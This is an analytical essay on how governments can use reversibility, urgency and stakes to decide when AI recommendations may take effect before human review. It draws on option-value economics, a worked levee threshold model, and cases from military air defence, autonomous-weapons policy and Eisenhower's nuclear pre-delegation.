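# Reversibility and urgency as criteria for which state decisions AI may accelerate

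## When waiting for human review is worth the delay

Governments can use reversibility and urgency to sort the decisions they make with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). Public bodies use AI in decision support systems, software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. The software produces a recommendation in seconds, but an official who wants to check it needs hours or days to pull the records, look at the alternatives and perhaps call a colleague. Accelerating a decision means letting the recommendation take effect with less human review than the decision would otherwise get.

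Officials cannot decide case by case whether to accelerate, because weighing each case would use up the time the software had saved. The state has to define in advance a fast track, on which it adopts recommendations quickly, and a slow track, on which people deliberate before anything takes effect. Sorting decisions between the two is hard even for the companies that build the most advanced AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that nobody can yet tell which important decisions those companies will always reserve for people. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid that may put households in a queue for human reviewers but "may not reject anyone on its own". Wrongly placing a household in the queue means a wasted trip for an aid worker, while wrongly rejecting one deprives a family of aid. The rule sorts decisions by how serious a mistake would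 be and does not take the software's accuracy into account.

### Urgency, reversibility and stakes

A decision is urgent to the extent that its decision window is shorter than the time a competent person needs to review it. The window opens when someone learns that a decision is needed and closes when the decision would come too late. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for automating software security, expresses the same idea as the ratio of the window to the review time. A ten-minute window is tight if a review takes an hour but comfortable if it takes one minute, so an agency can make a decision less urgent by reviewing faster. It can also make a decision more urgent through its own pace or tools, a worry that AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran has raised.

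Stakes are the size of the harm if the decision is wrong, whether the mistake is acting or failing to act. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on handing tasks to AI agents, uses the word "criticality" for roughly this. Errors in warning can lead the state to act on a false alarm or fail to act on a real threat.

Reversibility depends on whether someone can undo a decision's effects, and how quickly, fully and easily. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. In public administration, Safin and Balta (2026) note in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a caseworker can easily amend a pending case note, but reversing a completed filing takes a formal cancellation or an appeal. They also stress that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises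 it.

The word "irreversible" is too loose on its own. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. For state decisions, it helps to ask separately whether an official can withdraw the order, whether anyone can undo its physical effect, and whether the state can fully compensate the people it harmed.

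When one state has wronged another, international law distinguishes between undoing a legal act and undoing what was physically done. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that drafts such rules, lists annulling a legal act as one kind of restitution and releasing a prisoner or returning property as another. Compensation becomes more important where restitution is impossible or its burden would be far out of proportion to its benefit. The commission adds that even fully restoring the earlier situation may not be enough, since the owner of a wrongly seized house has meanwhile lost the use of it.

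A judge can annul a wrongful detention order in a morning and the prison can release the detainee that evening, but someone held for eight months cannot get that time back and may also have lost a job and a flat. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) defines a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when whatever can be done is not enough. The difference between withdrawing an order and repairing its harm matters for Canada's impact levels, which grade automated decisions partly by reversibility, and it was large in Australia's Robodebt scheme of automated welfare debts. An agency that sorts decisions by reversibility should therefore ask whether the order can be withdrawn, whether its enforcement can be stopped, and whether the harm can be repaired, and then go by the worst of the three answers.

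### Degrees of acceleration

Several arrangements fall between full deliberation and full automation. With advice only, the software proposes options, and a person weighs them and acts. With quick human approval, the software prepares the action and waits for a person to approve it. A faster arrangement is for the software to announce what it will do and go ahead after a set interval unless a person objects. With automatic action, the software acts first and informs people later. This leaves them with review afterwards, in which they check the action once it has begun and can stop it and undo what they can.

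Engineers have used finer scales for decades. Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation in 1978, and a presentation at GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems, lists them. Advice corresponds roughly to levels two to four, approval to level five, objection to level six, and automatic action to level seven and above.

Replacing a requirement for approval with a right to object makes a large difference in an office, even if it looks like a small step on such a scale. When an official is asleep, overworked or away from the desk, an action that needs their approval is blocked, but one that they can only stop by objecting goes ahead.

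Quick approval can also slide towards automation without anyone deciding that it should. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved problems of systems that wait for human approval. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), on language models in military planning, ties a meaningful human decision to having enough time and being able to compare the proposed courses of action critically. Shorter decision cycles and automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends, erode both, even where a person remains formally in charge. The share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch is therefore a better measure of review quality than whether a person must formally approve each decision. The threshold worked out below depends on that share.

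### Why an open option has value

Economists have found a reason to delay an irreversible act that applies even to a decision-maker who is not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, set it out in 1974 for the development of wild land. Fisher (1997) explains it in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* with a two-period example. The owner of a tract can develop it now or later, and development is final. Nobody yet knows what the tract will be worth developed or wild, but everyone will know at the start of the second period. An owner who waits can develop the tract only if that turns out to be the better use, while one who develops now cannot reverse the decision.

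Waiting and then choosing is worth E[max(develop, preserve)], the average value of the better option in each outcome. Fixing the later choice now is worth max(E[develop], E[preserve]), the higher of the two options' average values. The first is never smaller than the second, and the difference between them is the option value.

Dixit and Pindyck made the same logic the centre of their 1994 book on business investment. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) had already illustrated it with a numerical example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has gone up is worth $386, so keeping the option open adds $86 even though building now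 is profitable. If the factory costs less than $642, however, the revenue lost in a year of waiting outweighs the protection against a low price, and the firm should build at once.

This argument applies to government decisions only under certain conditions. Fisher stresses that postponement has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, adds that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that in Arrow and Fisher's model the information arrives with time, whatever the owner does about the land. A government file, however, has to be reviewed before anyone learns from it, so three days in an in-tray only delay the decision. Waiting can also be the irreversible choice. In climate policy, the OECD's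 example, money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, but it is also too late to prevent warming that has already happened.

*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same economics, that irreversible acts demand a much higher threshold and that a system built to maximise expected value will commit too early. The higher threshold does follow from the economics, but the claim about expected value is only half right. The OECD's version also compares only expected values, but it counts waiting as one of the options. A system that maximises expected value commits too early when "wait and check" is left off its list of options.

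### A threshold for acting before review

Medicine has long used thresholds of this kind. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which a doctor treats when the probability of disease exceeds a level set by the value of treating or not treating, in both the sick and the healthy. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

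A government deciding whether to wait for review can calculate a similar level. Suppose a river authority's software warns of a flood and recommends breaching a levee upstream to flood farmland instead of a town. The case and its amounts, in millions, are invented. The flood is real with probability p. If the alarm is false, the breach costs C in losses the authority cannot recover. If the flood is real, the delay for review costs D in extra damage to the town. Reviewers catch a share q of the false alarms and, for the moment, reject no true ones.

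Acting at once brings an expected loss of (1 − p)C. Reviewing first brings pD + (1 − p)(1 − q)C: the cost of delay when the flood is real, plus the cost of the false alarms that reviewers let through. Acting at once is the better choice when

p > qC / (qC + D).

Suppose D = 120 and reviewers catch every false alarm, so q = 1. A needless breach ruins the harvest, a loss of C = 80. The threshold is 80/200, or 0.4, and the authority should wait for review unless the flood is at least that likely. Now suppose the authority has a gate instead of the levee. The gate diverts the river into an old channel, and staff can close it again the next morning. A needless diversion causes a loss of C = 5, so the threshold drops to 5/125, or 0.04, with the same flood, software and reviewers. The table adds two weaker grades of review and gives the expected losses when the flood has a probability of 0.3.

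| Action | C | q | Threshold for p | Loss if acting at once | Loss if reviewing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach the levee | 80 | 1 | 0.40 | 56 | 36 |
| Breach the levee | 80 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 56 | 47 |
| Breach the levee | 80 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 92 |
| Open the gate | 5 | 1 | 0.04 | 3.5 | 36 |

Review adds only delay when reviewers catch no errors, and they can miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. The radiologists were choosing among several categories and the system was simulated, so the figures are only a rough guide to other kinds of review. If they applied to the river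 authority's reviewers, the threshold for the levee would fall to between 0.12 and 0.23.

The direction of the error also matters. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, teachers corrected deliberately inaccurate marks on student work. When a mark was too harsh, their corrected marks stayed 22 percent further from the objective rating if it was labelled as coming from an AI. The label made no measurable difference when the mark was too lenient. An agency should therefore measure separately how often its reviewers catch wrongful refusals and wrongful grants.

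A low catch rate lowers the threshold, but it is a reason to skip review only if the rate can't be raised. In the table, perfect review of the levee decision saves 20 million compared with acting at once, while review that catches four false alarms in five saves about 9 million. The authority could reasonably spend the difference, about 11 million, on better reviewers. Ghanem suggests that reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the machine's, and that managers plant known errors to find out how many reviewers miss.

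Reviewers also reject some true warnings. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) counts reviewers' errors in both directions, and the formula can do the same. If a missed flood costs 600 and reviewers wrongly dismiss one true warning in twenty, the average cost of review when the flood is real rises from 120 to 144, and the threshold for the levee falls from 0.40 to 0.36.

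Urgency affects the decision through D, which grows with the length of the review. If the window closes before the reviewers finish, the authority loses the full 600 and the threshold falls to 0.12. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers' attention as a scarce resource, so more time on one draft means a longer wait for the rest. Software that doubles the number of recommendations can therefore increase the loss from delay for every case in the queue, even if the river is rising no faster.

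Raising the stakes by multiplying both C and D by ten does not move the threshold, but it does affect whether a review is worth an official's time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for checks that each have a fixed cost. Review is worthwhile when the probability of an error exceeds the remaining error rate after review plus the ratio of the review's cost to the loss from an error. The larger the loss, the less the cost of review matters. If all the amounts in the levee example were divided by a million, the perfect review would save 20 instead of 20 million, which would not pay for an hour of work.

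All these calculations depend on p being accurate. An agency that handles thousands of similar cases a year can compare the software's past scores with what happened, but there is no such record for a flood that comes once in a century. If the software reports 0.45 and the true figure is 0.35, the authority breaches a levee that it should have left alone until the review was done. The same error doesn't change the decision about the gate, because both figures are far above 0.04. A reversible measure can still be the right choice when the probability is wrong, and this may be the best practical argument for preferring such measures.

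### What the threshold leaves out

The formula measures a human reviewer's value only by the errors the reviewer catches, but under public law a person who is about to lose a benefit may have a right to be heard even if hearings seldom change the result. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) lists the doctrines of American administrative law that an agency's use of AI has to satisfy, including procedural due process, equal protection and the limits on passing on delegated power. Li argues that some tasks that are trivial for a computer still need a named person who answers for the outcome. One could add a penalty for illegitimate decisions to C, but nobody knows how large it should be, and whoever chose the figure would in effect decide whether review is worth the delay.

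Hostile states and fraudsters, unlike rivers, study the rules of the authority that monitors them. An opponent who learns that any warning above 0.4 triggers action without review can fabricate such a warning, or keep a real attack just below the threshold. Ghanem therefore treats exposure to adversaries as a separate criterion. Where adversaries can shape the inputs and no independent check exists, the machine may inform the decision, but a person must make it. Rivalry can also weaken the case for waiting. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) shows that an advantage to moving first reduces the value of waiting and may eliminate it. Two governments that each fear the other will move first could both give up a delay that both would have preferred to keep.

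The formula also needs C and D in the same unit. Flood damage to barns and shops can be measured in money, but if the breach might drown a farmhand, the authority has to weigh a death against damage to three thousand houses, and the division can't settle that choice. Sunstein's second conception of irreversible harm covers such losses, which it treats as different in kind from what they are weighed against, though not infinitely valuable. People do make such choices, but they need reasons that others can examine, and working those out takes time and is hard while the water rises.

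### Four combinations

Leaving stakes aside, a decision can be urgent or not and reversible or not. When it is neither urgent nor hard to undo, as with the order in which inspectors visit restaurants, it matters little whether the decision waits for human review. The agency can let the software draw up the list, then check a sample itself.

Demolishing an old building is irreversible and can usually wait. Suppose a few weeks of delay does 2 units of harm and a wrongful demolition does 80. If human review catches every error, skipping it is justified only when the probability that the recommendation is correct is above about 0.98. Hardly any recommendation is that certain, so these decisions should wait for review however good the software is.

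Opening the river gate is urgent and reversible, so it makes sense to let the AI act quickly and review the decision afterwards. Ghanem calls this arrangement an action envelope. An accountable person defines in advance what the machine may do quickly, and every action in the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. For the gate, this means someone has to come back in the morning to close it.

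Decisions that are both urgent and irreversible are the hard case, as when the flood is an hour from the levee and review takes three hours. On the figures above, the authority should breach the levee at any probability over 0.12, even though nearly nine in ten alarms at that level are false. Ghanem's framework would rule out an AI breach, because actions outside the envelope that cannot wait "are simply not available to the machine". At a probability of 0.3, however, doing nothing has an expected loss of 180, compared with 56 for breaching.

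Both answers are uncomfortable, and once the alarm sounds the authority has no others. Before then, it can build a gate, or place gauges further upstream to allow more time to decide. It can also decide beforehand when a breach would be right and give its engineers advance authority, which is permission to act without asking again once stated conditions are met. People still make the judgement, but before they know the particulars of the case.

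## Rules of engagement and automatic air defence

Long before AI, armed forces had to decide who may act without asking first, because an anti-ship missile can hit before headquarters replies. They set this out in rules of engagement, which are orders that tell units when, where and against whom they may use force. These rules stay within the law of war and are often stricter than it requires, since a government may have political reasons to forbid an attack that the law would allow.

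### Who may fire without asking

The US standing rules of engagement, whose best-known public version dates from 2005, assign authority to use force according to the reason for using it. A unit commander has the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces, or against people and property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. The commander decides whether either is present from the facts known at the time, and does not need permission to respond.

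Most other uses of force need authority from higher up. A senior authority can declare an enemy force hostile, and units may then attack anyone they identify as a member, whatever that person is doing. A commander must request permission to use a weapon or tactic that the rules reserve for a higher level.

The division follows urgency fairly closely. A unit under attack has seconds or minutes, while an attack that the United States begins can usually wait for a general or a minister. The rules also favour reversible steps. When time and circumstances permit, a unit should warn an approaching force and give it a chance to turn away before firing on it.

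Rules of engagement are weakest where they depend on judging hostile intent. A crew can see a hostile act, but judging intent means predicting what someone else will do next, and under the rules "imminent" need not mean immediate. The officer making that prediction may have only a few minutes of radar data.

### Planned strikes and fleeting targets

No air strike can be undone, so reversibility cannot help to sort planned strikes. American planners sort them by stakes. An analyst first confirms that the target is military and checks it against a list of protected sites such as hospitals, then compares the distance to the nearest civilian building with the reach of the weapon's blast and fragments. If the building is too close, planners try a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse, another angle of approach or a time when fewer people are nearby. If none of these is enough, they use the floor area within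 reach and the number of people likely to be inside to estimate how many civilians would die. The higher the estimate, the more senior the person who has to approve the strike.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had to approve any strike expected to kill more than about 30 civilians. *The New York Times* reported that year that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and got approval for all of them. If the rule prevented any strikes, it probably did so by discouraging commanders from proposing the worst ones.

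The military's planning cycle for strikes usually takes about three days, which is too slow for a target that may drive off within the hour. For such targets officers use dynamic targeting, in which they go through the same checks in minutes with whatever intelligence they have. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, American officers used drones to follow a white Toyota through the city for some eight hours. Believing the driver was preparing another bombing, they fired in self-defence when he parked in a courtyard. The driver worked for an American aid group, and the missile killed ten civilians, including seven children.

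The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found that video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch. He recommended measures to counter this bias, such as assigning someone in the room to challenge the prevailing view. The officers may have had only minutes to choose when to fire, but they had had most of a day to test the belief behind the strike. An agency that judges urgency only at the last step will treat the whole decision as urgent, including the parts it had time to check.

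### Stark and Vincennes

On 17 May 1987 the frigate USS Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. About an hour before the attack, an American radar plane reported an Iraqi jet, which the frigate's crew later tracked on their own radar. Iraqi pilots often flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran and had never fired on an American warship, so the crew expected this jet to pass. It turned towards the Stark about four minutes before the first missile struck, but the officers on watch missed the turn. The first of two Exocet missiles was probably already in the air when a sailor first radioed the pilot to ask who he was. The Stark never fired, and the attack killed 37 of its sailors.

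The Navy's investigators, under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, concluded that the rules in force already allowed the captain to warn the jet and, if it kept coming, to shoot first. The crew could also have radioed earlier, locked a fire-control radar onto the jet, turned the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire, and switched its automatic gun out of standby. They could have reversed these steps a minute later, and none would have hurt an innocent pilot.

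The Pentagon nevertheless revised the rules for the Gulf. The new version gave more weight to hostile intent and made clear that captains did not have to wait to be hit before firing. The United States also published notices asking aircraft near its warships to identify themselves by radio.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport also used by the Iranian air force. The Airbus was in the air for about seven minutes. By the official account, the captain had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of it as a possible threat and deciding to fire. His crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 descending towards the ship. One operator had reported a military identification signal, which had probably come from another aircraft on the ground, and others said the plane was losing altitude while the ship's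 own data showed it climbing. One officer said it might be a commercial flight. The crew sent repeated warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The Vincennes fired two missiles that brought down the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) attributes the shootdown to poor preparation, arguing that the ship's Aegis combat system worked as designed but its operators misread ambiguous signals under stress. Training would probably have helped, and a second opinion from outside the fight might have too. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles to the east, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat.

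The two decisions were almost equally urgent. Each crew had roughly four minutes, too few to consult anyone ashore, and each captain had authority to fire in self-defence. Urgency justified leaving the decision to the captain, but it did not help him decide whether to fire. The crews had different expectations. On the Stark, a year of harmless Iraqi flights made an attack seem very unlikely. The Vincennes was already in a gunfight, and its officers knew about the attack on the Stark and knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas.

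The threshold for acting before review gives some idea of how hard the choice was. Suppose a few more minutes would have been enough to identify the aircraft, but by then the ship could no longer have stopped an attack. If a missed attack would kill 37 people and firing on a false alarm would kill 290, the captain should fire only if an attack is more than 89 percent likely. If the attack would kill the cruiser's whole crew of about 400, the threshold falls to 42 percent. A captain in that position knows neither death toll, since the blip might be an airliner or a patrol plane with a crew of five.

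The revised rules pushed captains towards a lower threshold for firing without giving them better information, which makes missed threats rarer and false alarms more common. Two incidents are too few to show that the change caused the second one. The old rules would also have allowed the captain of the Vincennes to fire if the aircraft had been what he thought it was. Only better identification reduces both kinds of error, and the crew had much of the information they needed for it on their screens.

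### Weapons that fire on their own

People made the decision on both ships, but the Stark's automatic gun, the Phalanx, could have fired without a human decision. The Phalanx is guided by radar and fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles within about 1.5 kilometres, a distance an Exocet covers in five seconds. In automatic mode it searches for fast objects approaching the ship, tracks them, opens fire, and corrects its aim by following its own bullets on radar. The Stark's Phalanx was in standby, and the ship's superstructure may have blocked its view of the missiles anyway.

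Aegis, the system on the Vincennes, links a powerful radar to longer-range missiles. Its crew can have a person decide every launch or set conditions in advance for speed, altitude, bearing and distance. In the most automatic setting, the ship fires at anything that meets those conditions unless someone stops it. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based counterpart, classifies objects on its radar by flight path and by whether they answer a coded identification signal. Its operators can approve each launch or put the battery in automatic mode, in which it fires at objects classed as threats unless the operators intervene.

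An officer who switches on an automatic mode is therefore authorising fire in advance. The officer decides that for the next hour, in this place, the system should shoot down anything that behaves in a certain way. The officer has time to think about that decision, but makes it before any particular target has appeared. President Eisenhower gave some commanders similar advance permission to use nuclear weapons, with far more at stake.

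### The exemption in Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", but does not ban such weapons. An earlier CSIS commentary, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in Pentagon policy. The directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that this standard varies with the weapon's function, its surroundings, the ways it might fail and the time available to engage.

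A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three of the department's most senior officials before formal development, and again from three before it goes into service. The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, and urgency is one of the grounds. The main exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come too fast, or in numbers too large, for people to handle each one.

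The exemption covers only weapons used for local defence of an installation with personnel or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board. These weapons may select only materiel (equipment) as targets, not people. An operator must be able to step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Exempt weapons must still pass testing and a legal review, and officials should record why the exemption applies.

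The directive deals with both the decision to fire, which may have to come within five seconds, and the decision to put a weapon into service, which can take months. The exemption is based on the speed of firing but removes a check on putting the weapon into service. That is easier to defend for the Phalanx, which navies have operated since about 1980, than for a new system whose errors nobody has yet seen. A separate clause lets the deputy secretary of defence waive senior review for any autonomous weapon "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to use such waivers sparingly and to make its reviews transparent.

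The directive's text may have changed in late 2026. On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was still pending on 24 July. Press reports on the Pentagon's AI and counter-drone policies in October and November mention no new version, but that is weak evidence that none exists. The exemption described above is the version in force since January 2023.

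A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He argued that an adversary might even provoke such an incident, because an ally whose citizens had died could close its bases to American forces. Hegseth had argued the opposite in a January speech, quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Supporting that claim requires evidence on both the harm from delay and the harm from imperfect alignment.

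Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a Pentagon memo of 5 November told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". Officials who follow it will collect evidence of the harm done by waiting but none of the harm done by haste. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would help to record the second kind. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would put the directive's review process into law and set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such records matter most for automatic weapons, because officers can correct a setting between attacks but not during one. NPR also reports that in a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative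 arm of Congress, three of ten officials working on military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, their Patriot batteries had an automatic mode and trained operators, and they faced a real missile threat. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the operators fired in self-defence.

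The British board of inquiry found several causes. The criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad and did not reflect the weapons Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed without warning its crew, and the battery lacked some of its communications equipment. The operators had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

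Training that rewarded speed had made the decision more urgent than the threat required. A minute was long enough for new information to arrive. An operator can wait until the last moment when an interceptor could still work, and one who fires as soon as the alarm appears gives up whatever the remaining seconds would have shown. When waiting a few seconds adds no risk, firing at once is justified only if the operator is certain of the threat.

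On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot. The unit's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the original directive, writes that the unit's commander ordered the launchers to be ready but did not order anyone to fire, and that the system launched as soon as it could because it was in automatic mode. If his account is right, nobody decided to shoot at that moment, because someone had already given permission by choosing the mode, and the people in charge had lost track of what they had permitted.

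The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It credited the system with success against all nine ballistic missiles it had engaged, but found three main shortcomings. Identification of friendly aircraft worked poorly, as exercises had already shown. Batteries received too little information from the rest of the air defence network. The operating procedures were largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the attacks were few and many friendly aircraft were flying. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

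The mismatch mattered because false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when few missiles are fired. By its figures, allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. Suppose that the system detects every missile and wrongly flags one sortie in 10,000, an invented rate. Those sorties would then produce about four false alarms. With nine missiles, nearly a third of all alarms would be false, but with 900, fewer than one in 200 would be. The same software in automatic mode can therefore be reasonable under a saturation attack and reckless when few missiles are fired.

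Switching the batteries off would also have put lives at risk. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile because of a timing error in its software, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. If operators must fire now or lose the chance, and a false alarm would kill two people while a missed missile would kill 28, an alarm that is right two times in three is easily reliable enough to act on. In the Tornado case, however, the operators could still have waited.

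### Limits that replace reversibility

An interceptor's strike is irreversible, yet the Pentagon gave automatic air defences a faster approval track than most other autonomous weapons. One reason is that human review in the last five seconds would add delay without catching errors. On its own, though, that argument would justify letting a machine shoot at anything that came close. Because a mistaken strike can't be undone, the permission is tolerable only with limits that make false alarms rarer or less harmful.

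An automatic defence system can identify a missile largely from where it is and how it is moving. Very few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at 300 metres a second and get within a mile of it, so an object that does is probably a missile. This inference can fail when friendly ships are nearby. In 1991 the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at radar decoys launched by the battleship USS Missouri, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri.

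The limit on targets makes mistakes less harmful as well as less likely. Airliners do not descend from the edge of space at several times the speed of sound, as ballistic missiles do, and an interceptor that mistakenly hits a stray rocket wastes only money. But a rule against selecting people as targets still allows the system to target equipment, including crewed aircraft. It does not protect a pilot whose aircraft the computer has mistaken for a missile, and it would not have saved the crew of the Tornado. Limiting targets to missiles and other uncrewed objects would protect aircrews better, provided that the system can distinguish these from crewed aircraft.

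Time limits matter because a larger share of alarms are false when an attack is unlikely, so automatic mode should be on only while an attack is likely. The directive requires weapons to complete engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or request operator input, but it leaves the commander to choose the period. A battery left in automatic mode for weeks because switching it off feels risky is still authorised to fire automatically after the threat that justified the mode has passed.

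Human supervision of automatic air defence adds less than the term suggests, because the operator reviews the gun's decisions only after it fires. An operator who sees it fire at the wrong object cannot recall that burst but can stop the next one, which keeps a single mistake from becoming a series.

Kreps proposes a different limit, based on the machine's own confidence. High-confidence identifications could permit immediate action, medium ones would go to a person, and low ones would require more information. Common thresholds would at least stop allied units from treating the same alarm differently, which is her main concern. But a confidence score doesn't measure who would die if it were wrong, so a level that justifies firing at a rocket over open sea may be far too low near an airport. The score can also be wrong in the cases that matter. Over Iraq, operators' screens showed a ballistic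 missile, with no sign that it was an F/A-18. An enemy who learns the criteria can also exploit them by imitation.

The directive relaxes some of these limits in a further exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. These weapons may still engage only materiel, but the attack they respond to need not be time-critical or a saturation attack. The case for acting without review is weaker here because less is lost by waiting when the vehicle under attack has no crew, and the exemption does not require that waiting be impossible.

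Limits on where and when a weapon may attack also become looser when it travels to its target. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The directive allows weapons without full autonomy to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, but it does not specify how long the targets count as the same group. A gun on a ship's deck does not raise this problem because the area it covers moves with the ship it protects.

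## Eisenhower's advance authority to use nuclear weapons

Between 1956 and 1960, President Dwight Eisenhower gave a few senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, a practice nuclear planners call pre-delegation. The authority outlasted his presidency, whereas an officer who switches an air defence battery to automatic mode gives permission to fire for an hour or so in one patch of sky. The government kept most of the details secret for about forty years, and many of the documents it has since released still have passages blacked out.

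Eisenhower's officials were trying to solve two problems: a commander under attack might have no time to ask the President, or might have no one left to ask. A draft from February 1957, which Wellerstein (2020) summarises in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, gives each as a separate ground for acting alone, but only the lack of time is urgency in the strict sense.

### Bombers over North America

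In the mid-1950s American planners feared a surprise attack by Soviet bombers. A panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of MIT, concluded in 1955 that air defence forces would have too little time to get permission once radar had detected the bombers. The panel asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). It also argued that the stakes were limited because the warheads were small, would explode high in the air, and together would have roughly the explosive power of one strategic bomb.

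Eisenhower approved this advance authority on 18 April 1956. His decision resembles the later exemption for automatic air defences, because there was little time to act and the authority covered only attacks on aircraft. A false alarm could have killed everyone on an airliner, which would have been irreversible, but it would not have destroyed a city.

This part of the policy became public in September 1957, when General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defence, told a magazine that he did not have to contact Washington before firing. Yet the National Security Archive recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, top defence officials wanted to meet any bomber attack with conventional weapons and did not realise how heavily the air defence plans relied on nuclear ones.

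### Conditions for acting alone

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorisation. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 analysis by the executive secretary of the National Security Council, lists three additions: defence against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. The authorisation would take effect only after the Pentagon wrote detailed instructions and the State Department and the President accepted them. Eisenhower approved a version in early 1959 and kept revising it until May 1960.

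The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, turned these instructions into orders for each commander. Their order to Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, appears with large gaps in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. The order lets the commander use nuclear weapons when the situation is clearly too urgent to wait for the President or a successor to decide, but only until the commander can reach one of them.

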